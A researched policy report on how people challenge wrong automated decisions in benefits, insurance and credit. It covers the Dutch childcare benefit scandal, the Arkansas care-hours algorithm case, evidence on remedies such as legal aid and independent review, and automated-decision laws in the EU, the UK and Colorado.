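The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance, based on a family's expected income and hours of care, and settles the account later. Parents have to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. For years, if a parent could not prove they had paid their full share, the authority cancelled the benefit for the whole year and demanded all of it back.

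Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, of which the state pays €9,000 and the parent owes €1,000, but the parent can prove paying only €800. Under the authority's all-or-nothing rule, the parent has to return the full €9,000. If the authority had paid 90% of the €9,800 that the parent could account for, the benefit would have been €8,820 and the debt €180.

Software played a smaller part in this than in the other cases. The authority used a self-learning risk model to choose which applications its staff should check. The Dutch data protection regulator found in 2020 that the model had taken into account whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that this was discriminatory. But employees carried out the checks, and people wrote the rule under which a missing receipt led to a debt of thousands of euros. Other parents came under suspicion because investigators suspected their childcare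 agency of fraud. The National Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the authority had stopped payments to 232 families in one such investigation.

The model made some parents more likely to face a check, and the all-or-nothing rule determined how much an error would cost them. Parents could not easily challenge their selection because the letter asking for documents did not say why the authority had picked their family. They often did not know which document was missing either, and some sent their paperwork several times.

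Parents could object to the tax authority, then go to a district court and finally to the Council of State, the country's highest court for most disputes with the government. The Council held for years that the law left no room for a partial benefit. A judge could therefore examine a case carefully, agree with the parent about every payment and still order the parent to repay the whole benefit.

The Council had respectable reasons for its harsh reading of the law. Judges are supposed to apply the law that parliament has passed, consistent rulings give parents with the same facts the same result, and parliament had wanted a tough approach to benefit fraud. But in October 2019 the Council changed its interpretation, ruling that parents who had paid part of the cost could keep a corresponding part of the benefit and that the authority had to consider whether a demand was disproportionate. The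 relevant law was still essentially the same, so the harsh reading had never been the only possible one.

A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that administrative judges had for years helped preserve a harsh practice that the law did not require. District court judges reviewed their own record in 2021 and found that they had followed the Council's rulings for too long. The Council also acknowledged that it should have changed its position earlier.

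Pressure had also grown outside the courts as journalists and a few members of parliament pursued the story, though it is unclear how much they influenced the 2019 rulings. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021 and promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. The new interpretation did not automatically correct old cases, so parents had to come forward again, this time to apply for compensation.

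### How Arkansas lawyers stopped a formula for everyone

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of help a disabled person would get with tasks such as dressing and bathing. From January 2016, the state's Department of Human Services used an algorithm instead, according to its *Court Ordered Information*. A nurse still recorded the person's condition, but the software used that information to place the person in a group with a set number of hours.

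The plaintiffs in the lawsuit described below said the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). That would leave someone who had 40 hours of help a week with about 23. The figure covers only the plaintiffs, and other people in the program may have lost less or even gained hours.

A person could dispute their own hours, and might win by showing that the nurse had written down a wrong answer. That would not help someone whose answers were all correct but whose group was given too few hours. To argue that the formula was wrong, they would have needed to know how it sorted people, which few could learn from a letter.

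Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, first challenged their own cuts in federal court in 2016 (Leagle). In January 2017, Legal Aid of Arkansas sued in state court for Ledgerwood and six others, this time over how the department had adopted the algorithm. State law requires an agency to give proper notice of a new rule and let the public comment before using it. The lawyers argued that the algorithm was a new rule and that the department had not given proper notice of it.

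This argument was clever because the department could not use the formula on anybody if it had adopted it unlawfully. The lawyers therefore did not have to present seven separate sets of medical facts to a judge or show that the software had miscalculated anyone's hours.

The state Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm in November 2017, agreeing that the department had failed to give proper notice. In *Contestability*, Bellovin uses the case as an example of courts treating a new computer system as a change in the rules. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ordered the department to stop using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule. The decision affected about 8,000 people, according to the Associated Press (2018).

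The victory was narrow. The court did not find that the algorithm was inaccurate or that nurses were better at the job, so the department could in principle announce the same formula, invite comments and adopt it again. Still, Landau and colleagues argue that public notice lets people challenge a system as a whole before it has harmed large numbers of them. With notice, patients, nurses and lawyers could have tested the formula on real cases in 2015, before it cut anyone's hours.

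The department issued an emergency rule that would have let it keep using the algorithm without public notice. Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reports that Griffen issued a second order a week after the first and told the department to explain why it was not in contempt of court. According to Associated Press (2018), Griffen then suspended the emergency rule and found the department in contempt, and the department appealed.

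Federal officials would not let the Arkansas agency return to its old system. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* quotes an email in which a federal Medicaid official said the state could not leave the hours of care to nurses' discretion. The federal agency had approved the program on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. Such a tool can be justified, since two nurses may give the same patient different hours. But the state had no approved alternative ready when the court stopped the algorithm. Its experience supports Landau and colleagues' recommendation that agencies build in a way to abandon an automated system before they start using it.

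In April 2019 the state Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding. Two justices dissented, and the chief justice wrote that the department appeared to have "circumvented" Griffen's order by going to the legislature, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order*. By then the department had moved to a different assessment system.

The lawsuit could stop future cuts, but nobody could give disabled people back the help they had already missed, such as a bath in 2016. The Australian government could at least return money with interest.

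### Would more appeals have helped?

Michigan is where more appeals would have helped most. If 93% of the computer's fraud findings were wrong, nearly everyone accused had a good case. The agency could have helped many more of them appeal by sending letters to their current addresses and giving them longer to respond.

In Australia, more appeals would have helped far less. There were 431 adverse decisions, roughly one for every thousand people with an averaged debt. If the department still applied each decision to only one person, ten times as many decisions would have helped only about one person in every hundred.

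Yet each of those rulings was relevant to everyone else's debt, because the Australian debts all depended on the same assumption about people's pay. Once a tribunal member had explained why that assumption proved nothing, the department had reason to doubt every debt that relied on it, including those of people who had never complained. Insurance denials are different, because an insurer that wrongly refuses one patient a scan may have been right to refuse the next.

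In the Netherlands, additional appeals before October 2019 would mostly have failed. Judges kept agreeing with the tax authority, so someone who looked only at the results might have concluded that it was making good decisions. A low reversal rate can mean that an agency rarely makes mistakes, but it can also mean that reviewers are making the same mistake as the agency.

Only seven people needed to sue in Arkansas, out of about 8,800 served by the program, or slightly fewer than one in a thousand. In Australia, hundreds of people, about the same proportion, won their own cases, but the debt letters kept going out.

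## What helps more people get a wrong decision corrected?

Institutions can make it easier to appeal, or they can correct errors without waiting for an appeal. Clearer letters, AI drafting tools, free advisers and lawyers help with an appeal, but the person still has to pursue it. Automatic review and reopening similar cases can help people who do little or nothing to challenge a decision. The table starts with the remedies that require the most effort from the affected person.

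| Remedy | What the person still has to do | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer notices | Almost everything | Interviews and focus groups |
| AI that drafts appeals | Gather records, check the letter and file it | Only an argument |
| Consumer assistance programs | Find the program and call it | Sums recovered, with no comparison group |
| Lawyers | Find one and stay in touch | Randomized trials with mixed results |
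| Benefits that continue during an appeal | Appeal, and ask in time | Interviews, with no data on use |
| Automatic review of upheld denials | File the first appeal | A comparison of two insurance programs |
| Automatic review of every denial | Agree to share medical records | Only an argument |
| Reopening similar cases | Nothing, or answer a letter | A few examples from welfare agencies |

### Letters that people can understand

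Many denial notices do not make the reason for the denial clear, according to *Denials and Appeals in Medicaid Managed Care* (2024), a report by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid. Most people in its focus groups did not understand why their plan had refused care. One patient's notice cited a lack of medical necessity, when the real problem was that the provider had left out some paperwork. If the notice had named the missing document, the provider would have known what to send.

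Plans replied that these letters are hard to write. They aim for about a sixth-grade reading level, but the reasons are often clinical, and some states require legal citations throughout. Letters can also arrive a week or more after the postmark, or never. If a plan writes to an elderly patient, a daughter who handles the paperwork may not see the letter in time.

MACPAC recommends better template wording for notices and the option to receive them electronically as well as by mail. The Congressional Budget Office expected these changes to add some administrative costs but not to change direct federal spending.

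The focus groups show that notices confuse people, but they don't show how many more people would appeal if the notices were better. All 22 participants had already filed an appeal, and most came through legal aid and ombudsperson offices, so the groups left out people who had given up. The reminders that raised tax credit claims by 41% suggest a simple letter can work, though claiming a credit doesn't involve arguing with an insurer about medical evidence.

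In June 2025, dozens of insurers pledged to use clearer language with patients, among other changes. Few people expect them to follow through meaningfully, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Process Policies in Medicaid Managed Care*.

Clearer letters should help people who have nobody to explain an unclear one. But a patient whose doctor promptly sends the missing document will gain more from a clear letter than one whose doctor doesn't return calls. Better letters could therefore narrow the gap in who understands a decision without doing much to change who gets a wrong one corrected.

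### Appeals drafted by AI

*How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, *TIME*, 2026) encourages patients to use their own AI tools to respond to insurers' AI. A general-purpose chatbot can explain what "not medically necessary" means, compare the denial with the plan's published criteria and draft a letter that addresses each criterion.

Chatbots can reduce the work of appealing. In the earlier example of a $350 blood test, an appeal that took four hours was worthwhile only if the chance of winning was above 34%. If a chatbot cuts the work to two hours, the threshold falls to 17%.

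Someone still has to get records from the physical therapy clinic, file on time and take the insurer's calls. The chatbot may also invent a detail of the patient's medical history, which the patient then has to catch. Some people won't want to give a technology company their medical records.

Making appeal letters easier to write could also lead to many more weak appeals. Insurers might respond by using software to sort them, as some already do with requests for care. A patient could then spend two hours less writing a letter but have no doctor read it closely.

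So far these are only arguments about what the tools should do. A seller's success rate wouldn't show whether they are right, because customers choose which denials to appeal. A better test would be for researchers to offer the tool to a random half of the people who have just received a denial, then compare how many in each half got the decision changed, including people who never opened the tool.

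It isn't clear who would gain most from using chatbots for appeals. A chatbot could give a patient some of the help that others get from a relative who works in hospital billing. But the people who think of asking one may mostly be those who would have appealed anyway, and a doctor's office with an appeals clerk can use the same software to file dozens more appeals.

### Free help from someone who knows the system

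The Affordable Care Act of 2010 authorized federal grants for state consumer assistance programs, which explain people's rights and help them resolve disputes with insurers. The Commonwealth Fund reports that the grants helped states recover more than $18 million for patients in the first year. Connecticut recovered $4.3 million in 2021, or about $1.20 per resident. Federal funding has ended, but 31 states and the District of Columbia still have programs.

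Those sums overstate what the programs achieved if some patients would have won without help, and they don't include staff costs. A bigger problem is that only 3% of people with insurance problems in the 2023 survey had called such a program.

Medicaid plans must help patients with an appeal if they ask. But many focus group members told MACPAC that plan staff knew little about appeals or gave them wrong information, and some did not want to ask for help from the company that had just refused them. They trusted ombudsperson offices and legal aid more.

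The main objection to these programs is that a state has to keep paying for advisers. A program that waits for calls may also widen the gap, because it helps people who notice the phone number and feel able to call. A program that phoned people after a denial would probably narrow the gap, but it would need more staff and access to private records.

### Do lawyers improve the odds?

*Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) reports a randomized trial of legal help whose result surprised the people who ran it. They worked with the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a student-run clinic that represents people in the Boston area, including in unemployment benefit disputes. The clinic had more callers than it could help, so a random draw decided who would be offered representation. Of 207 claimants, 78 got an offer, and the clinic gave the other 129 the names of other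 legal services. An administrative law judge then heard each case from scratch.

Claimants with an offer won 76% of the time and the others 72%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for the claimants' backgrounds, Greiner and Pattanayak estimated a 95% interval for the effect of an offer that ran from 6 percentage points worse to 9 points better. The offer also lengthened the wait for a decision from about 37 days to about 53.

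Delay is most harmful to people whose claims the agency initially refused, since they have no benefits while they wait. In this group, those offered help won 70% of the time, compared with 65% for the others, but waited about eight days longer for their cases to finish. If that five-point difference were real, offering help to 100 of these people would win benefits for five more. It would also make about 65 others wait an extra week or so for money they would have received anyway.

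The blog post *Iatrogenic Legal Assistance* (2011) treated the trial as evidence that the offers had hurt claimants. That fairly describes what happened to the 65, but it leaves out the possibility of the five. "Iatrogenic" is the medical term for harm caused by treatment.

Many legal aid lawyers disliked the study for other reasons, which are listed in *Service Delivery, Resource Allocation, and Access to Justice* (Selbin, Charn and colleagues, 2012). Critics said the trial measured offers of help rather than help itself, and tested students rather than experienced lawyers. They also worried that research would take resources away from clients and that opponents of legal aid would use the result to cut its funding.

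The objection about offers has some merit, because some people turn an offer down and some without one find help elsewhere, which makes the groups with and without an offer more alike. The trial could not establish whether having a representative changes the chance of winning. But a clinic can only decide whom to offer help, so the effect of an offer is still worth knowing.

Selbin and colleagues, who had spent much of their careers in legal services, were not surprised by the result. Most unemployment cases depend on how the person left the job, the rules of evidence are relaxed, and the agency assembles the file before the hearing. Claimants have also worked recently, so they may handle procedures better than many other legal aid clients. Years of pressure from Boston's employment lawyers could have made the hearings easier for claimants without lawyers.

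Lawyers may matter more in complicated cases. Selbin and colleagues point to a later trial in a Massachusetts district court, in which tenants facing eviction did much better when experienced lawyers offered to represent them. In a similar trial in a housing court, full representation had no clear advantage over limited help.

None of these trials involved insurance. An insurance appeal that needs only a missing test result is probably more like an unemployment hearing than an eviction case. Challenging an algorithm is harder, and few patients could do it alone. The Arkansas plaintiffs had legal aid lawyers.

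The unemployment trial also can't show whether legal help leads more people to appeal. All 207 claimants already had a case before a judge and had found the clinic's phone number. To learn about people who never get that far, researchers would have to offer lawyers to a random sample of everyone who receives a denial.

Lawyers are expensive, and legal aid offices already turn many people away. Free representation narrows the gap if it goes to people with no other help, but finding it takes some knowledge and energy. Lawyers might do more good by bringing a steady stream of similar cases to change how an agency treats everyone. The legal scholar Gary Bellow called this "focused case pressure", and Selbin and colleagues note that nobody had tested it.

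### Keeping the benefit during the appeal

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer a hearing before it cuts off welfare payments. Someone with no other income could be destitute by the time a later hearing proved the cut wrong. The Court accepted that the state would pay some people who turned out not to qualify, and that it might never recover the money. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to require such a hearing before the government stops disability benefits, which do not depend on financial need.

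Medicaid patients have a similar protection. If a private Medicaid plan ends or reduces care it had already approved, the patient can ask to keep receiving the care during the appeal. Someone whose plan wants to cut home care from 40 hours a week to 23 would keep all 40. The rule doesn't help a patient whose plan refuses a new request for an MRI, because there is no existing care to continue.

The patient has to ask within ten days of the date on the notice, or before the cut takes effect if that is later. Notices often arrive several days into that period, according to MACPAC. Many focus group members had not known about the right, and several learned of it only after they found legal aid, so the protection currently favours people with good contacts.

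The risk of repayment also puts people off. A patient who loses the appeal may have to pay for the extra care if the state allows plans to recover the cost. A patient disputing 17 hours of care a week, at an invented price of $30 an hour, would risk owing $4,080 after an eight-week appeal. Yet some of the people MACPAC interviewed, including state officials, had never heard of a plan collecting this money. The risk may therefore discourage patients without saving plans much money.

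MACPAC recommends a longer deadline and wants notices to mention repayment only in states that allow it. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that extending the deadline would not substantially affect the federal budget. One objection is that people may appeal just to keep care they no longer need. Federal rules don't require states to record who uses the protection, so it is hard to know how often this happens.

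The gap would probably narrow if people kept their care during an appeal without having to request it separately. Plans would also have a reason to decide quickly, since they would be paying for that care in the meantime. This is plausible, but interviews can't show how many more people would appeal or win.

### Automatic review after the first appeal

Medicare Advantage plans must forward the denials they uphold on appeal to an independent reviewer, but no federal rule requires private Medicaid plans to do the same. In *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* (2023), the HHS Office of Inspector General argues that this difference also affects the first appeal, because a plan has a reason to examine denials carefully when it knows an outsider will check every one it upholds.

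In 2019, Medicare Advantage plans reversed 82% of appealed denials, while the 115 Medicaid plans in the study reversed 36%. Medicare's independent reviewer then overturned only 9% of the denials it received. This suggests that plans had already corrected most mistakes on appeal, though the reviewer may also have been too deferential.

Medicaid plans also refused a larger share of requests than Medicare Advantage plans (12.5% versus 5.7%), and the two programs' patients need different kinds of care. Medicare Advantage plans might be protecting their star ratings as much as responding to the review itself.

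Comparing a company's results in both programs removes some of these differences. KFF reports that in 2025, Centene reversed more than 90% of appealed standard denials in Medicare Advantage but no more than 48% in Medicaid. That fits the inspector general's argument. But UnitedHealth reversed 81% in Medicaid without automatic review, and Kaiser reversed only 40% in Medicare Advantage with it. States could test the idea properly by introducing automatic review for some Medicaid plans before others.

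Optional review helps far fewer people. Of the 37 states in the study, 14 let Medicaid patients ask for an independent medical review, and the reviewers overturned 46% of the denials they saw. But patients and doctors sent them only 5% of the denials that plans had upheld.

At the study's average rates, 1,000 Medicaid denials lead to about 112 appeals, and plans uphold the denial in about 72 of them. If review is optional, about four of the 72 go to a reviewer, who reverses two. If review is automatic, all 72 go to the reviewer, who would reverse about 33 at the 46% rate, or about six at Medicare's 9%. The true number is probably in between, since people who ask for a review are likely to have stronger cases than those who don't.

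In either system, the other 888 denials stand because nobody filed the first appeal.

MACPAC recommends that every state offer independent review, mainly at the patient's request. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that this would increase direct federal spending by less than $500 million over ten years. That estimate doesn't cover automatic review, which would create more work for states. States without independent review told the HHS Office of Inspector General that they lacked resources or thought the existing appeals were adequate. As a compromise, MACPAC suggests making review automatic only for certain critical services or especially vulnerable patients.

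Automatic forwarding narrows the gap among people who file a first appeal, because they don't have to find the energy for a second. But it doesn't make up for weak evidence. If the patient's doctor never sent the crucial test result, the independent reviewer may also uphold the denial.

### Reviewing denials that nobody appealed

In 2023, California legislators considered a proposal to send every denial of mental health care for young people to the state's independent medical review, without the family having to appeal. It stalled in the Assembly Appropriations Committee because of its cost, according to Capital & Main.

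A revised bill, SB 294, would have made plans reconsider their own denials first. Children Now (2024), an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, argued that plans could then correct their own mistakes, leaving less work for the state regulator. Plans would pay for the independent reviews, and families would have to agree before anyone sent their private health information to a reviewer. The bill passed the state Senate in January 2024, but Plural Policy's *SB 294* (2023) lists no passage in the Assembly.

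Cost is a serious objection to reviewing every denial. In 2024, Medicare Advantage plans upheld roughly 90,000 denials on appeal. If the independent reviewer had to check all 4.1 million denials instead, it would have about 45 times as many cases. If 13% of those denials were wrong, as in the inspector general's audit of denials from 2019, reviewers would read seven or eight files for every mistake they found. Members might pay for this through higher premiums.

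Plans might issue fewer wrong denials if they expected someone to check each one, which would reduce the cost of review, but this effect is untested. Better initial decisions can correct many errors without any review, as Chicago's new property valuations did.

A smaller program could start by reviewing the most harmful denials, such as decisions to end nursing home coverage, even when no one appeals. Patients who miss the noon deadline for a fast appeal would still get a review. This would narrow the gap more than a helpline or a better letter could, because patients would not need the strength to ask for a review.

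### Reopening similar cases after one reversal

One successful appeal can reveal that other people received the same wrong decision. A state official told MACPAC that overturned denials are a concern because many other patients often receive similar denials and don't appeal. If the institution that issued the denials reopened those cases itself, these patients could get a correction without knowing about the error.

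This works best when the mistake is in a rule. The insurer that refused a patient a walker because they had already received a cane was applying a limit that Medicare does not have. Everyone else it refused for that reason has the same argument, and the insurer could find them by searching its records. Suppose it had refused 400 patients a walker this way and only 40 had appealed. Reopening the other 360 cases would get those denials reviewed, although some might be justified for another reason.

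It works less well when the denial depended on one patient's symptoms, because a reviewer who finds that one patient needed a scan learns little about whether the next patient needs one.

Some states use reversals to improve future decisions. One state told the HHS Office of Inspector General that independent reviews had helped it address clinical criteria plans used that often led to reversals. This protects later patients but does not by itself correct the earlier denials.

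Welfare agencies have reopened old cases on a large scale, but only under pressure. After lawsuits, Michigan reviewed its past fraud findings, including those against people who had never complained, and Australia cancelled debts based on averaged income. These examples don't show that an agency will reopen old cases after losing a single appeal.

Searching old files takes staff time, and the correction may come too late. A patient who was denied a walker two years ago may have since bought one, recovered or died. A refund would help the patient who bought a walker, but not someone who went without and fell.

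A duty to reopen hundreds of cases could also make an institution fight harder over the first one, or settle it before a ruling, as the Australian department did with Madeleine Masterton's debt. A rule could avoid this problem by counting every reversal on the same ground, including voluntary ones, and requiring a wider search for other affected cases once there are several.

Reopening similar cases after a successful appeal should narrow the gap, because an appeal by someone with a good lawyer would also help people who have none. Much of that benefit is lost if those people must apply for the correction. In the second Robodebt settlement, only about a third of those eligible had registered by the deadline.

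## What do laws on automated decisions leave to the person affected?

Laws on automated decisions differ in who has to act before an error is corrected. Most combine duties on institutions, such as assessing software for risks before using it, with rights that people can use once a decision has gone against them. In 2025 and 2026, the UK, the EU and Colorado each relaxed, postponed or repealed duties on institutions while leaving most individual rights in place, so correcting errors now depends more on the person affected.

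### Five ways a challenge can fail

A right that people have to use for themselves can fail at several points. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, describes five kinds of contestation failure, which a refused loan can illustrate:

- Opacity: the bank gives no reason for the refusal.
- Explanation without evidence: the bank blames a short credit history, but the applicant can't check whether it read the file correctly.
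- Evidence without a forum: the applicant can prove the file is wrong but has nowhere to take the proof.
- A forum without standards: the bank hears appeals, but its reviewers can decide them however they like.
- Standards without remedies: the bank admits the mistake and doesn't fix it.

Stewart argues that most laws deal with opacity but neglect evidence. In 168 legal cases about algorithms from 2012 to 2025, challengers who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases that had ended. Those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. In four of the cases without evidence, the institution had given a detailed explanation, but the challenge still failed.

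The contrast is probably too strong. As Stewart acknowledges, lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a case already looks good. Stewart also counted challengers in borderline cases as having evidence if they could make a specific, testable claim about the software, which is easier to do with a strong case.

Stewart proposes letting people test the software themselves. A 58-year-old job applicant with a score of 0.42 could change her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, see the score rise to 0.71, and ask the employer why. None of the laws below gives people that right.

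All five failures happen to people who are trying to object. They don't cover a patient who gets a clear letter and has somewhere to appeal but never appeals.

### Article 22 and the credit-scoring cases

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An institution can still make such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

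In December 2023, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, although it looks like a right that people have to claim. An institution can therefore break the rule even if nobody objects.

That case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA then told the applicant their score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

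Without that ruling, the applicant might have had nobody to challenge. The lender could have said that a person made the decision, and SCHUFA could have said that it only calculated a score. It is less clear how the ruling applies when a bank's own software produces the score and a clerk approves it.

In February 2025 the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Showing how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. A company that wants to withhold something as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority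 or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

Showing how different data would change the result comes close to the testing Stewart wants, but the company decides which data to vary. Stewart notes that the SCHUFA ruling did not address whether people can test the system.

The Austrian case shows how much persistence the right can require. A court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed the customer a better explanation, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, so the customer had to go back to court over a €10 phone contract. Few people would do that for their own benefit, although the resulting judgment now helps everyone who asks for an explanation.

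Other parts of the GDPR require less of the person. Institutions must assess the risks of this kind of decision-making before they start. If they correct someone's data, they must normally tell the organisations they shared it with, which should spare the person from having to get the same error fixed at several agencies.

### Oversight and explanation in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness, help authorities decide who gets public benefits, or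 set prices for health insurance. The list does not appear to include systems that private insurers use to decide whether to refuse to cover a particular treatment.

Article 14 applies whether or not anyone complains, but it only requires that oversight be possible. The overseer doesn't have to check every decision. They could monitor a credit model and still not notice that one applicant's file contains another person's default.

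Article 86 is the part of the EU AI Act that an individual can use. It lets people ask for a clear explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system's output if they believe the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies even when a person took part in the decision, which Article 22 of the GDPR often doesn't. But it gives no right to a review or correction, so people need another law to get the decision changed.

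Both articles were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main requirements for the systems described above, including Article 14, until December 2, 2027. Article 86 kept its original date, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were also postponed, so people may not be able to rely on it before December 2027.

### The UK's new default

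The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and then replaced Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new rules took effect in February 2026. Previously, an organisation could let software alone make a significant decision only under one of the three exceptions. Now it can do so on almost any lawful basis, but the old kind of restriction still applies to decisions that rely on especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. A health insurer therefore has less to gain from the change than a bank.

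In return, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. People had most of these rights before, but software can now make most of these decisions, and an employee has to review one only when someone objects.

Supporters of the change argued that the old restrictions discouraged useful automation. Their argument is reasonable for decisions that software usually gets right and people can easily check, such as whether an applicant is old enough for a bank account. Loosening the restrictions is riskier for decisions like those in Australia, where debts were calculated from averaged income and people often lacked the payslips to disprove them.

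### What Colorado repealed

Colorado passed the first broad US law on high-risk AI in 2024. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms, to run risk management programs and to assess each system's impact every year. *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) reports that the legislature dropped all three in 2026.

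The 2024 act also let people correct their data and appeal decisions, with human review where technically feasible. The 2026 act keeps similar rights. So the legislature mostly removed the part of the law that would have worked without anyone having to complain.

The 2024 act was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, but legislators replaced it before then. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that called it "excessive State regulation", and in April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in federal court with the Justice Department's support. On May 1, legislators introduced Senate Bill 26-189 to replace it. The Senate first approved the bill by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).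 The new act applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

PYMNTS's favourable account, *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), presents the change as a shift of focus from the technology to its results. The new act does cover some software that the old one missed. Marmor and colleagues point out that a program no longer has to infer anything to be covered, so one that only checks whether an answer falls within an acceptable range would qualify.

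Colorado's new act does not require anyone to look for errors that affect people who never complain. Someone doing an honest impact assessment might have found such an error affecting thousands of people. But impact assessments can also become paperwork that nobody acts on, in which case the state has lost less than it seems.

### Human review, if someone asks

Suppose a landlord's software sets a tenant's deposit at $2,500 when similar tenants pay $1,500, and the difference keeps her from taking the apartment. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the landlord must have told her beforehand that it uses such software, though a prominent link on its website is enough. Within 30 days of the decision, it must send her a plain description of the decision and the software's role, and an explanation of her rights. It is then up to her to ask for her data, correct factual errors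 in it and request "meaningful human review".

The act defines this kind of review in some detail. The reviewer must have the authority to approve, change or override the decision and must:

- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training in how to do the review;
- not default to the software's output;
- know enough to understand what the output is for, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

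A reviewer who approved 50 decisions in 10 seconds could not meet this standard. But the standard applies only to reviews that people request, so the landlord's original decision needs no human involvement. Medicare's rules for private plans, by contrast, require someone to reassess a patient before ending coverage, whether or not the patient objects.

The right to a review also applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the act sets no deadline for completing one. The right to correct data does not extend to opinions, predictions or scores. The tenant can have her file corrected if it shows an eviction that never happened, but if the file is accurate and the software wrongly predicts that she will damage the apartment, she can only ask for a review.

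### The fight over Colorado's rules

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by January 1, 2027. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would have made companies' letters to applicants much more useful than many denial notices. A company could not cite only its internal standards, but it could cite an applicant's credit score and length of employment. It would also have to disclose any risk score it used.

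If missing information caused the refusal, the letter would have to name what was missing, which Medicaid denial notices have not always done. But the company would not have to accept the missing document until the person requested a human review, so even someone with an easily fixed problem would have to start a formal process.

According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the draft also addressed the vague phrase "commercially reasonable" by presuming that a company should provide a review when a decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need. The law firm Seyfarth reports that the reviewer would, where feasible, have to be independent of the original decision-maker and able to work without the software's help.

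The attorney general's office published a revised draft on October 6, and both sides objected to it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) gives the view of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. The Chamber objects most strongly to the rule for deciding whether software influenced a decision. The draft presumes that it did if the decision-maker looked at the software's output about a person and then made a decision consistent with it. Crenshaw argues that a careful reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently, and that the presumption discourages companies from using human reviewers at all.

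The presumption requires the company to produce the records it holds. Agreement doesn't prove influence, but the company can rebut the presumption with records of an independent review, while the person affected has no way of knowing what the reviewer read. The patients suing UnitedHealth have spent three years trying to establish a similar influence by nH Predict.

The draft would also require companies to name the sources of their data, including specific data brokers. Crenshaw considers this unworkable for companies with many suppliers and wants them to disclose only categories, such as "public records". For someone whose file contains another person's default, the broker's name may be the most useful fact, because they need to get the broker's copy corrected too.

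Crenshaw argues that the draft's provisions on human review go beyond the act, which "requires only" a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision. The act also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the software, two conditions that Crenshaw omits.

Consumer advocates want stricter rules. EPIC, a privacy group, called the draft a positive step but said at the October 26 hearing that many of the rules would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

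### Who enforces the act, and who is exempt

People can't sue under Colorado's new act if a company ignores their request for a review, because only the attorney general can enforce it. They can still sue under older laws, such as those against discrimination. Penalties under the new act can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

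Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee. One part-time employee can't check many letters or reviews, so enforcement will probably depend heavily on complaints. People who don't know they have a right to a review are unlikely to complain that they didn't get one.

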